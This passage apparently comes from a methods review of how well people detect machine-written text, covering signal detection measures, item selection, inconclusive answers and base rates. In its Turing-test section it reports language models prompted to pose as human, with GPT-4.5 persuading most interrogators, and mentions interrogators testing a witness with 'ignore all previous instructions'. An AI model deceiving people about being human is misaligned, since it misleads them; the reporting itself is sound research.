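| Picked by the researchers | 96 | 5.37 | 0.13 |

The model, prompts and human poems were the same for both groups, so the difference comes from how the machine poems were picked. The second score isn't clearly above chance, but people may not have been guessing, since the data are compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 58%. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the size of the effect may have changed. The claim in the paper's title that people "cannot differentiate" machine poetry from human poetry holds at most for the poems that the researchers picked.

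The two-curve model from signal detection theory can be used to estimate an upper limit on the effect of picking, by assuming that the person picking and the judges have the same impression of every text. If a person keeps the most human-like of ten outputs, that output will on average lie 1.5 standard deviations below the mean of the machine curve. The best of three would on average lie 0.85 standard deviations below it. For a model whose random outputs give a d' of 1.5, picking the best of ten could therefore bring the average machine text down to the level of the average human one.

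Human texts can go through selection too. Editors and generations of readers have already filtered Maya Angelou's poems, while nobody had filtered the random GPT-2 poems. Köbis and Mossink's first experiment had the opposite imbalance. They drew the human poems at random from the acceptable entries of 30 untrained writers, but the machine poems also had to have some poetic feature, such as rhyme or alliteration. Judges were right 50.2% of the time.

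How selective a study should be about machine outputs depends on the use it is testing. A student can generate five essays and submit the best, whereas a bot that posts automatically sends whatever the model produces. A study should report the model and version, the date, the full prompt with any examples, how many outputs were generated for each one used, who chose among them, and any later edits.

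### When both writers have a chatbot

So far, each text has had either a human or a machine author. Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that researchers have no agreed definition of machine-generated text and usually test only the output of simple, direct prompts. One definition the paper quotes includes anything that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". Under that definition, a student's essay that includes a chatbot's corrections counts as machine text, although many teachers would call it the student's own.

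One solution is to make machine-edited text a separate category. Besides the original abstracts, *LLM or Human?* included versions that a model had written from the full paper and versions that it had rewritten from the original abstract. Judges correctly identified 18 of 33 rewritten abstracts, but they also labeled 15 of 32 original abstracts as rewritten. They recognized only 3 of the 33 fully generated ones. Judges seem to have often expected that a model had edited an abstract, but rarely that it had written the whole thing, which a test with two categories would not have shown.

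*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) describes an experiment without such categories. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available on the same screen. Twelve saw a warning that an AI detection tool would analyze their text, and nine did not. Then 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and said which was "written by a human". They did not know that both writers had access to a chatbot. They chose the warned writer's text in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons.

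Most of the 41 texts were nearly word-for-word copies of the chatbot's answers. When a judge compared two such copies, there was no right answer, so the choice shows only which one seemed more human. Tabach deceived the judges to find out whether the warning changed the writing. The design can test that, but it can't measure how well people detect AI writing.

One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message. Judges saw this person's two texts 178 times and picked them as human 133 times (75%), the clearest sign in the study that judges could recognize human writing. Without this writer, the warned group's share falls to 52.1%. By the paper's own statistical test, chance alone would then produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, though Tabach emphasizes that the effect survives. The test also treats all judgments as independent, although the same 41 texts appeared repeatedly,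 so the evidence is weaker than the 7% suggests.

Tabach finds no difference between the groups in features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and concludes that judges noticed something these measures miss. A simpler explanation is that several warned writers stopped using the chatbot, while none of the unwarned ones did. A few human texts among the warned writers' pieces could raise that group's score without changing what its typical text is like. Using the chat logs to sort the texts by how they were written would have tested this directly.

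### Easy and hard items

Even when authorship is certain and the texts are well matched, some texts are easier to judge than others. In Tabach's study, the share of judges who picked a text as human ranged from 30% to 76% from text to text. The texts at both ends of the range had about 80 to 110 judgments each, too many for chance to explain the spread.

An easy test is a poor measure of skill. Fingerprint examiners do extremely well on the commercial proficiency tests that many laboratories use, but untrained people can also get many of the answers right. In *Three Attorneys Participate in Fingerprint Proficiency Testing*, the lawyers Max, Cavise and Gutierrez (2019) describe taking such tests and question what level of competence the tests measure. Examiners' high scores on these tests are a poor guide to how often they go wrong on difficult prints. Testing lecturers on unedited chatbot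 essays has the same weakness if students who cheat usually edit theirs.

Robson and colleagues also simulated making the pairs of prints easier, and examiners and novices both approached perfect scores until no measure could separate the two groups. A test that is too hard also hides expertise, because everyone is close to guessing. Giving the same items to untrained people can reveal either problem.

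Differences in difficulty distort the results more when a study compares two sets of items. Robson and colleagues simulated a training course that had no effect. Novices compared 24 pairs of prints before the course and 24 other pairs afterwards, and the researchers made some of the later non-matching pairs so easy that everyone was sure of the right answer. More than half of the simulated experiments showed a statistically significant improvement with three easy pairs, or with only two when performance was measured by AUC.

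Even a few easy items matter, because the real novices in their study got about 48% of non-matching pairs right. Replacing one of those pairs with one that everybody gets right therefore adds about half a correct answer per person, and replacing three adds 1.6 correct answers out of 24, or 6.5 percentage points. Testing more people doesn't help, because they all get the same easy pairs, and a larger group only makes the false improvement look more certain. Lengthening the test reduces the problem slowly. With four easy pairs in the second set, it took up to 96 pairs before most of the experiments stopped showing a false improvement in percent correct or d', and up to 192 for AUC.

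The same thing could happen in a study that trains teachers to spot generated essays and then tests them on a different set, or in one that compares two models using a few texts from each.

### Drawing the items at random

If the experimenter draws a new random set of texts for each judge from a large pool, easy items are spread by chance across groups and stages instead of all landing in one. Drawing human and machine texts separately keeps the number of each fixed. To compare two groups, the experimenter can pair their members and give both partners the same set, as Robson and colleagues did. Training studies can use a simpler method with two fixed sets, in which half of the judges take set A first and the other half take set B first.

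Random sets make individual scores harder to compare, because some judges draw harder texts than others. Item response models can correct for this by estimating the difficulty of each item and the skill of each judge together. CSAFE (2025), a research center for forensic statistics, recommends them for fingerprint studies because they allow fair comparisons between examiners who worked on different prints. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

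P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − skill))

A judge with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of judging an item of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 2. But a judge who nearly always answers "human" gets nearly all the human texts right, so the model's estimate of skill would include some of that bias. It is safer to model the chance that the judge answers "machine", with separate terms for the judge's bias and ability.

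A small pilot with real judges is a better guide for balancing the difficulty of the sets than having experts rate each text beforehand. According to CSAFE, fingerprint examiners rate difficulty poorly, overrating it for middling items and underrating it for both very easy and very hard ones.

A fixed set of texts is useful for ranking individual judges, because small differences between them are easier to detect when everyone reads the same texts. For claims about machine writing in general, which texts are in the pool matters more than how they are assigned to judges. If the pool's ten generated essays all came from one prompt, even a thousand judges with random sets can show only how recognizable those ten essays are.

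## Choosing the task and the answers judges may give

Once the texts are ready, the experimenter has to choose the judges' task. Judges can read one text at a time, compare two side by side, read the transcript of someone else's conversation, or question a hidden partner themselves. The same person can score quite differently on these tasks without being any better or worse at recognizing machine text.

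### Single texts and pairs

Judging one text at a time is closest to what a teacher does with an essay, and it gives the experimenter separate hit and false-alarm rates. In a forced choice between a human and a machine text, every wrong answer is both a miss and a false alarm, so a school can't learn from a study that uses only pairs how often its teachers would accuse honest students. But pairs remove most of the problem of bias, since even a judge who suspects everything has to pick one text. The judge may still favor the text on the left, but the experimenter can cancel that out by putting the machine text on a random side.

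Pairs are also easier. The judge picks the more machine-like text, and is right whenever the machine text made the stronger impression. On average, the two impressions differ by d'. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The share of pairs that the judge gets right is therefore

PC = Φ(d'/√2)

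With single texts, half of them machine-written, an unbiased judge is right Φ(d'/2) of the time.

| d' | Correct on single texts | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

Raw percentages from the two tasks are therefore not comparable. A score of 70% corresponds to a d' of about 1.05 on single texts but only 0.74 on pairs.

The conversion assumes that the two impressions vary independently, which may not be true if both texts are on the same topic. A dull topic can make both seem machine-like, and comparing them cancels that out. If the impressions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference falls to 1, and a judge with a d' of 1 gets 84% of pairs right. Very long texts could lower accuracy, because judges may half forget the first while reading the second. The formula is good enough for a rough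 comparison between studies, but an experimenter who wants to know how much the format matters should test the same texts both ways.

The wording of the question can matter too. People in the study by Zhao and colleagues were better at picking the machine's answer than the human one, although "Which is human?" and "Which is AI?" should be equally hard when there is one text of each kind. A study should report its exact question and use the same one for every group it compares.

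### Questioning a live partner

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, through typed messages and then makes a forced choice about which is the human. Many later experiments used a simpler version, in which the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is a person or a machine.

Results from the two-party version are easy to misread. In a 2024 experiment, interrogators took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, say this suggests that people were no better than chance. But Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, report that interrogators in the same experiment took real people for human only 67% of the time. Interrogators thus identified GPT-4 as a machine 46% of the time (the hit rate) and mistook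 people for machines 33% of the time (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d' of about 0.3. They had a slight ability to tell GPT-4 from people and a bias toward answering "human".

Jones and Bergen expected the three-party version to be harder for the machine, because interrogators can compare it directly with a person and know that exactly one witness is human. They ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

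The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The plain prompt told a model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results describe a machine they had put effort into preparing.

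The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. The last column converts the combined result into the interrogators' d'.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.9 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.2 |
| LLaMa, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.5 |
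| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.1 |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona passed easily, with interrogators judging it to be the human in 73% of its games. If they had been unable to tell the witnesses apart, they would have picked the machine about half the time. Instead they noticed a real difference but misread it, for a d' of about −0.87. Reversing all their verdicts would have identified the real person in 73% of the games. The experiment is strong evidence that GPT-4.5 could deceive these people, and also evidence that its conversation differed from the human witnesses'.

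LLaMa's 56% is an average of 45% among undergraduates and 65% among Prolific workers, and the second figure is clearly above chance. The average looks more like indistinguishability because it is not significantly different from 50%, but two groups that err in opposite directions can also produce such an average.

ELIZA was there to check that interrogators were paying attention. If they had answered at random, ELIZA would also have won about half its games. The experimenter can add the same check to a test of written texts by including a few from a much weaker model.

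A live test also measures how well judges ask questions. In 61% of the games, judges made small talk, such as asking about the witness's day or job. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. The result also depends on the human witnesses, who may give lazy answers that a machine can easily beat if they have no reason, such as a bonus, to prove they are human.

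UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the version of the study published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. That version adds a replication with 15-minute conversations, in which models again passed as human, and brings the total to nearly 500 participants. The result therefore doesn't depend on a five-minute limit, although 15 minutes is still short compared with most online friendships. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online workers, possibly because they could quiz each other about campus life.

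### Reading somebody else's conversation

Most people who come across a chatbot on social media only read its exchanges with others. To imitate this, an experimenter can show judges transcripts of earlier Turing tests. These judges can't choose the questions or see how long each reply took.

In 2024, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave 500 transcripts of two-party tests to 109 students, who read 50 each. The readers were right 48.6% of the time, while the original interrogators had been right in 64.8% of the same conversations. The interrogators may have done better because they could ask their own questions, but the researchers warned that the groups also differed, since the interrogators came from social media and the readers from a university.

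A year later, *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones) drew both groups from the same student population and alternated the two parts. The 111 live participants played 616 games, and 50 readers made 2,500 judgments of the transcripts. Readers were right 60% of the time (d' about 0.7) and interrogators 64% (d' about 0.8), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from differences between the two groups of judges. The new readers also agreed with the original interrogator's verdict in 68% of cases, compared with 55% in the first study.

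Questioning may still be useful. The interrogators may have asked questions that revealed little, in which case reading the answers would be about as good as having asked. A fairer test would train interrogators in the tactics that worked best for Jones and Bergen's participants, then compare them with people who only read the same conversations.

Transcripts can also mislead if their length depends on the interrogator's judgment of the witness. Surprisingly, readers in the 2024 study did worse on longer transcripts. The original interrogators could stop early, and probably did so when a witness had revealed what it was, so the short transcripts may have contained the clearest evidence. Running every conversation for a fixed time avoids this problem.

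### Letting judges answer "cannot tell"

A judge faced with a bland three-line review may want to decline to answer. Forensic examiners can do this by calling a comparison inconclusive, but people have disagreed since about 2019 about how to score those answers.

As Albright explains, the option gives a judge two cut-offs instead of one. The judge says "machine" above the upper cut-off, says "human" below the lower one, and declines to choose in between. The table shows the results for a judge with a d' of 1 whose cut-offs are equally far from the midpoint between the curves.

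| Distance from midpoint | Texts declined | Correct when answering | Apparent d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 69% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 76% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 62% | 82% | 1.8 |

The judge has the same ability in all three rows but differs in willingness to answer, which changes the difficulty of the texts left in the calculation. Albright calls low error rates that leave out inconclusive answers "uninformative products of circular reasoning", because they show that examiners do well on the items they find easy.

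Robson and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated fingerprint examiners who became more and more willing to say "inconclusive". The examiners seemed to improve if the researchers dropped those answers, but seemed to get worse and draw closer to the novices if the researchers scored each one as half right.

Giving half credit for an inconclusive answer treats it as a random guess, but people who decline to answer often have some idea of the answer. To test the effect of an inconclusive option, Robson and colleagues relabeled the examiners' least confident ratings, 6 and 7 on the 12-point scale, as inconclusive. Comparing the results before and after shows that they relabeled 147 answers, of which 94 (64%) had been right. An examiner who used the option would lose credit for knowledge that a forced answer would have revealed.

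### The dispute over inconclusive answers

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an examiner's inconclusive answer can be an error. They consider it correct only if the marks hold too little information for a decision. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler disagree and would leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate. They reason that two marks either come from the same source or don't, and an examiner who gives no conclusion has claimed neither. Swofford, Lund and colleagues observe in *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science* (2024) that people have proposed nearly every possible way of counting inconclusive answers.

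Each position has a serious problem. Dror and Scurich need a way to establish how much information is enough, and ground truth doesn't provide one. One proposal is to go by what most examiners say, but most could be too timid or too bold. The problem is worse for text, because there is no accepted standard for whether 60 words are enough to identify their author. Arkes and Koehler's rule lets an examiner get a perfect record by declining every difficult case.

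Swofford and colleagues suggest assessing whether an examiner followed the method separately from how well the method distinguishes matching from non-matching items. If a school told its staff never to judge a text of under 100 words, a lecturer who declined to judge a tweet would be following the method. But if the method required staff to decline most texts, it could still be nearly useless to the school.

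The choice of rule has large effects in practice. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, reviewed studies of firearms examiners, who decide whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. In some regions, examiners said "inconclusive" far more often when the guns were different than when they were the same. One reason is that some laboratories forbid examiners to rule out a gun based on fine scratches alone. An examiner there who thinks two bullets came from different guns may have to answer "inconclusive".

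In a large American study of bullet comparisons, published by Monson, Smith and Peters in 2023, examiners called 20% of matching pairs and 65% of non-matching pairs inconclusive. A signal detection reanalysis later that year calculated d' from their answers in three ways. Dropping the inconclusive answers gave 3.8, an extremely high value. Grouping them with "different gun" gave 3.2, and grouping them with "same gun" gave 1.5.

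The reanalysis then tried a model with three curves, for matching, non-matching and inherently inconclusive evidence. No study had deliberately included items of the third kind, so part of the data was made up and the results only illustrate the method. In the 2026 commentary *‘Inconclusives’*, Biedermann rejects the third category, arguing that items vary in difficulty but "inconclusive" describes an examiner's answer, not the evidence itself. This applies to text too, since even a text that nobody can judge was produced by a person or a machine.

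The rule for counting inconclusive answers matters less when examiners seldom give them. In a study of handwriting examiners, 114 of 3,713 answers about samples from different writers (3.1%) wrongly attributed them to the same writer. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the total included 547 inconclusive answers, without which the rate is 3.6%. He also objected that the researchers had counted only definite wrong answers as errors, leaving out those in which an examiner wrongly said that two samples were "probably" by the same writer. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that examiners use "probably" deliberately, to convey weaker evidence. Researchers who use a rating scale in a text study face the same choice, and should decide before seeing the data whether "probably machine" counts as judging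 a text to be machine-generated.

### Separating hesitant judges from difficult texts

Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, propose checking which judges declined which texts before choosing how to score "cannot tell" answers. Suppose eight judges read the same four texts, and a quarter of all answers are "cannot tell". These answers reflect the judges if two of them declined every text and the other six declined none, but they reflect the text if all eight declined the same one.

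Real results fall in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate how much the share of inconclusive answers varies from examiner to examiner and from item to item. The proportion they attribute to the examiners is

r = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

They applied this to Ulery and colleagues' fingerprint study and to the bullet study, using a statistical model to account for examiners seeing different items. For the fingerprints, r was 7% for matching pairs and 20% for non-matching pairs. For the bullets, it was 37% and 87% respectively, among examiners who had ruled out at least one gun from fine marks. Whether an examiner called a non-matching pair of bullets inconclusive thus depended much more on the examiner than on the bullets.

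Luby and Kadane then count that proportion of the inconclusive answers as failures to reach the right conclusion. For non-matching fingerprints, the failure rate is about 4%, compared with a reported error rate of 0.1%. For non-matching bullets, it is 51%, compared with 0.8%. In most of these failures, an examiner declined to clear someone, so the failure rates are not rates of false accusation.

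Biedermann welcomes the attention to patterns but suspects that the failure rate implicitly treats some inconclusive answers as errors. The reasoning from variance to failure also has a gap. If every judge declined the same ten texts out of excessive caution, r would be zero and none of those answers would count as failures, even though bolder judges might have got most of them right. The method usefully measures disagreement about when to decline, but it can't show how often declining was a mistake. It also requires researchers to publish each judge's answer to each item, which would be good practice in text studies anyway.

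### One set of answers under three rules

The group-chat experiment by Yan and colleagues let judges answer "not sure," so it shows how the rule for counting answers affects the results of an AI-detection study.

| | "AI" | "Human" | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI teammate** | 217 | 358 | 110 |
| **Human teammate** | 245 | 495 | 147 |

There are 712 right answers, 603 wrong ones and 257 "not sure".

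- If the experimenter drops the "not sure" answers, accuracy is 712 out of 1,315, or 54.1%.
- If they count as wrong, it is 712 out of 1,572, or 45.3%.
- If they count as half right, it is 840.5 out of 1,572, or 53.5%.

The results don't justify reporting either that people beat chance or that they did worse than a coin toss. Under the first rule, 54.1% is less impressive than it seems, because most of the teammates were human and a participant who always answered "human" would have scored 56%. Under the second rule, chance is about 42% rather than 50%, because that is how often someone would be right if they answered "not sure" for 16% of teammates and tossed a coin for the rest.

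Here d' varies much less than accuracy. It is about 0.12 if the experimenter drops the "not sure" answers or counts them as "human", and 0.09 if the experimenter counts them as "AI". It changes so little because participants were unsure about AI and human teammates almost equally often, 16% and 17% of the time. The firearms examiners used "inconclusive" mainly for non-matching bullets, and their d' depended heavily on how those answers were counted. Experimenters who offer a "not sure" option should therefore report how often judges used it for each kind of text.

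The rule can also decide which group looks better. Robson and colleagues discuss a study by Bird and colleagues in which professional handwriting examiners and novices tried to tell genuine writing from disguised writing. The novices were right more often than the examiners (80% of the time against 73%), but they were also wrong more often (12% against 4%). The examiners gave more inconclusive answers (23% against 8%).

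| Inconclusive answers | Examiners | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 95% | 87% |
| Counted wrong | 73% | 80% |
| Counted half right | 84.5% | 84% |

Bird and colleagues concluded that part of the examiners' expertise is knowing when they have enough information to decide. Robson and colleagues point out that novices would probably also decline more often if told to answer only when extremely confident. If an instruction can make people decline more often, doing so looks more like caution than skill. The data can't show which it is, because nobody knows how either group would have answered if forced to choose. The examiners could have scored anywhere from 73% to 96%, and the novices anywhere from 80% to 88%.

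### Asking two questions

Robson and colleagues recommend asking judges two separate questions, in either order. Every judge must say which source is more likely, either as a plain choice or on a rating scale. Judges also say whether the evidence is sufficient for a conclusion. The forced answers about the source give a d' or an AUC that doesn't depend on how willing people are to commit themselves. The answers about sufficiency show which items they would have declined in practice.

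Albright would instead have examiners choose on every item, with no inconclusive option, and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale. The results are enough to draw a full ROC curve and to show how often an examiner is right at each level of confidence. But confidence alone doesn't show what a judge would do. A reader who is 80% sure that a machine wrote a hotel review may well ignore the review, while a lecturer who is 80% sure about an essay may rightly think 80% is too low to accuse a student. In a study of misconduct cases, the second question should therefore name the consequence, as in "Would you report this essay on the strength of the text alone?"

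For the judge with a d' of 1 and widely spaced cut-offs, a study with only a "cannot tell" button would show that the judge answers 38% of the time and is right in 82% of those cases. Adding the second question would also show that the judge classifies about 69% of all texts correctly, and about 61% of those that the judge would rather have declined.

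## Setting the share of machine texts

Most tests use equal numbers of human and machine texts. Each experiment by Russell and colleagues, for example, used 30 articles of each kind. With an even split, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate affect accuracy equally, and the chance level is 50%.

An even split also gets the most information from each text. If only 10% of the texts are machine-written, the hit rate is based on few texts, and the experimenter needs about 2.8 times as many texts in total to measure an unbiased judge's d' with the same precision.

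### Accuracy when machine texts are rare

Outside the laboratory, people seldom see equal numbers of human and machine texts. A lecturer may get two generated essays in a hundred, while bots may write most of the reviews of a product.

Suppose that 10% of the texts are machine-written, that both kinds of error matter equally, and that a judge has a d' of 1. The best-cut-off formula then gives a β of 9 and a c of ln(9)/1, or about 2.2. With this cut-off, the judge calls only 4.5% of the machine texts and 0.35% of the human texts machine-written, and is right 90.1% of the time. Someone who always answers "human" is right 90% of the time, so the judge's ability adds about one correct answer per 1,000 texts.

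The table shows the same calculation for other judges, each using the best cut-off.

| d' | Correct when 50% are machine texts | Correct when 10% are machine texts | Hit rate when 10% are machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 69% | 90.1% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 93.0% | 46% |
| 3 | 93% | 96.6% | 78% |

A judge with a d' of 1 who ignored the base rate and kept c at 0 would catch 69% of the machine texts and be right 69% of the time overall. Someone who answered "human" every time without reading would be right 90% of the time. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless as a measure of ability when one kind of text is rare, and a study with a skewed mix should report the hit and false-alarm rates instead.

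### What judges assume

Judges may not expect half the texts to be machine-written, even when they are. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), participants read 16 self-presentations for dating, hospitality or professional profiles. A language model had generated half of them, but participants called 53.8% "likely" or "definitely" human-written, and the remaining answers included "not sure". In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave over 70% of their "definitely" votes to "human", although the two kinds of text were equally common.

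These judges may have thought that machine text was rare or been inclined to take writers at their word. Either way, a leaning toward answering "human" can make ability hard to see. Suppose a judge with a d' of 1 wrongly believes that 10% of the texts are machine-written and sets the best cut-off for that share. If half the texts are in fact machine-written, the judge will score 52%. The same judge would score 69% after learning the true share.

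### Fingerprints and faces

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of machine texts shown to human judges. The best evidence on how people respond to a skewed mix comes from other tasks, particularly comparing fingerprints and faces.

Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, had 287 people judge 100 pairs of fingerprints each. The share of matching pairs was 10%, 50% or 90%, and half of the participants got feedback after every answer. People more often missed a match when matches were rare, and more often mistook a non-matching pair for a match when matches were common. Both effects appeared only with feedback, and they came mainly from changes in response bias (c) rather than sensitivity (d').

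A follow-up by Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, tested 116 forensic science trainees and 108 novices. Everyone judged 100 pairs of fingerprints and got feedback after each one. Fifty of the pairs matched for some participants, and 90 matched for the others.

| | 50% matching | 90% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Non-matching pairs called a match | 45% | 70% |
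| Matching pairs called a non-match | 29% | 13% |
| c (negative values lean toward "match") | −0.24 | −0.90 |

The researchers found no reliable change in d'. Trainees were slightly better than novices at telling the prints apart, but their cut-offs moved just as much. Only half of the trainees had any training in fingerprints, so the study is weak evidence about working examiners. Having some participants rate the similarity of five regions of each pair before answering didn't reduce the effect.

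The participants moved their cut-offs much less than the best-cut-off formula requires. The rates in the table give a d' of about 0.7. At that d', the best cut-off shifts by about 3 when the share of matches rises from 50% to 90%, but the participants' cut-offs shifted by only 0.66. Participants with 90% matches were right about 81% of the time, and they could have reached 90% by calling every pair a match.

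Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, asked people whether two photographs, taken a year and a half apart on average, showed the same person. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when these made up half of the pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. (Papesh gives the second figure as 45% in Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?*.) The effect persisted in further experiments that let people correct their answers, made them say how certain they were, or allowed them a second look.

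### Moved cut-offs or lost sensitivity

Miss rates alone can't show whether people moved their cut-offs or became less sensitive, so researchers also need the false-alarm rates.

The largest body of data comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials and one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, c was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, meaning that people were much less willing to report a target. d' differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The shift in c is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half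 of the eligible comparisons, but the main conclusion would be wrong only if the overestimate were huge.

Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, did find that sensitivity sometimes fell when mismatches were rare. In three experiments, students compared a photograph of a face with the photograph on an ID card. When both photographs came from the same day, the share of mismatches affected c but not d'. When they were taken at least six months or a year apart, d' was also lower when mismatches were rare.

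These last two experiments had only about nine people for each combination of mismatch rate and feedback. The correction for perfect scores may also have lowered d'. As the paper describes it, the correction changes a perfect rate to 1 − 2/N, where N is the number of items of that kind. A participant who made no errors would get a d' of about 3.5 with 50 pairs of each kind, but only 2.9 with 10 of one kind and 90 of the other. The correction can't be the whole explanation, because the area under part of the ROC curve was also smaller when mismatches were rare.

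Overall, the evidence for moved cut-offs is strong, while any loss of sensitivity seems to be smaller and may occur only with difficult items.

### Whether judges need feedback

Growns and Kukucka found that a skewed mix had an effect only when participants got feedback. In the second experiment by Weatherford and colleagues, the response criterion c also shifted only with feedback, but in the third it shifted without any. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies with none. Feedback thus strengthens the effect, but people sometimes respond to a skewed mix without it.

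Signal detection theory may explain why feedback matters so much. If 10% of the texts in a set are machine-written, an unbiased judge with a d' of 1 will label about 35% of the set as machine-written. Without feedback, the judge can estimate the mix only from these answers, so machine texts seem far more common than they are. For a judge with a d' of 0.5, the figure is 42%, which is hard to distinguish from an even split.

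Without feedback, the cut-off can move the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time and never learned whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. If the same happens with text, readers who rarely see machine writing might start to suspect that bland human writing is machine-generated.

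An earlier face-matching study, which also gave no feedback after each trial, found no increase in misses when only one pair in 50 was a mismatch. Weatherford and colleagues offer another explanation for that result. The earlier study compared the groups on a final mismatch that was hard to spot, but the group that had already seen many mismatches had seen mostly obvious ones. That group may have missed the final mismatch because it had learned to expect larger differences.

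### Telling judges the share

If the experimenter tells judges the true share of machine texts, they all start with the same information, as interrogators do in a three-party Turing test. The experimenter can then use the formula to work out where the judges' cut-offs should be. But judges may not use this information fully. Growns and colleagues note that explicit warnings have largely failed to stop people from missing rare targets.

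If the experimenter doesn't tell judges the share of machine texts, the test is closer to ordinary reading, but the bias measure c reflects both the judges' caution and their guesses about the share. The experimenter can partly separate the two by asking judges, before the first text and again after the last, what they think the share is. This would have been useful in the experiment by Loth and colleagues, where nearly every fragment was machine-written.

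The experimenter can also give different groups different figures for the share of machine texts in the same set, as Laubrock did with language models. With human judges, this means lying to at least some of them and explaining the deception afterward. They may also stop believing the figure if feedback contradicts it.

A study can avoid the lie by varying the real share while keeping some texts the same for every judge. Each judge could read 100 texts, including the same 10 human and 10 machine ones. If 0, 40 or 80 of the other 80 texts are machine-written, the overall machine share is 10%, 50% or 90%. The experimenter tells each group its true share, then compares c and d' on the 20 shared texts. These should come late in the session if the aim is to see how experience of the mix affects judges.

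### Quotas and coin tosses

Judges who know that exactly 30 of 60 texts are machine-written can use their earlier answers to decide later ones. Someone who has already answered "machine" 30 times may call all the remaining texts human. Knowing the number also hides bias, because if a judge makes sure to answer "machine" exactly 30 times, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 100%, and c is 0 however suspicious the judge tends to be.

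Feedback makes counting much more effective. A judge who knows the quota and learns the right answer after each text can always guess whichever kind has more texts left. This judge would average 34.4 correct answers out of 60, or 57%, without reading anything. In a test with five texts of each kind, the average would be 65%.

Matching human and machine texts by topic can create pairs that each contain exactly one machine text. In the experiments by Russell and colleagues, a judge who noticed that two articles had the same title could infer that if one was machine-written, the other was not. That would turn the task into a forced choice between the two.

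To keep judges from gaining anything by counting the machine texts they have seen, the experimenter can toss a coin for each item, or have a computer do so, and show a machine text if it lands heads. With matched articles, the toss decides which version of each title the judge sees, so no title appears twice. For a 10% share, the computer picks a machine text with 10% probability each time. Judges can then know the probability without being able to predict the next item from earlier ones. But unless they also know that the tosses are independent, they may still expect the numbers to even out.

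The drawback is that judges see different numbers of machine texts. If a fair coin decides each of 60 items, a judge will usually see between 22 and 38 machine texts, and this variation does little harm. But with 20 items and a share of 10%, about 12% of judges would see no machine texts, so their hit rate couldn't be calculated. If the experimenter needs fixed numbers, the next best solution is to keep the quota secret and give no feedback until the end.

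### From the test to the world

An accused writer needs to know how likely it is that a text is machine-written, given that a judge has called it so. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the base rate p where the judge works:

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

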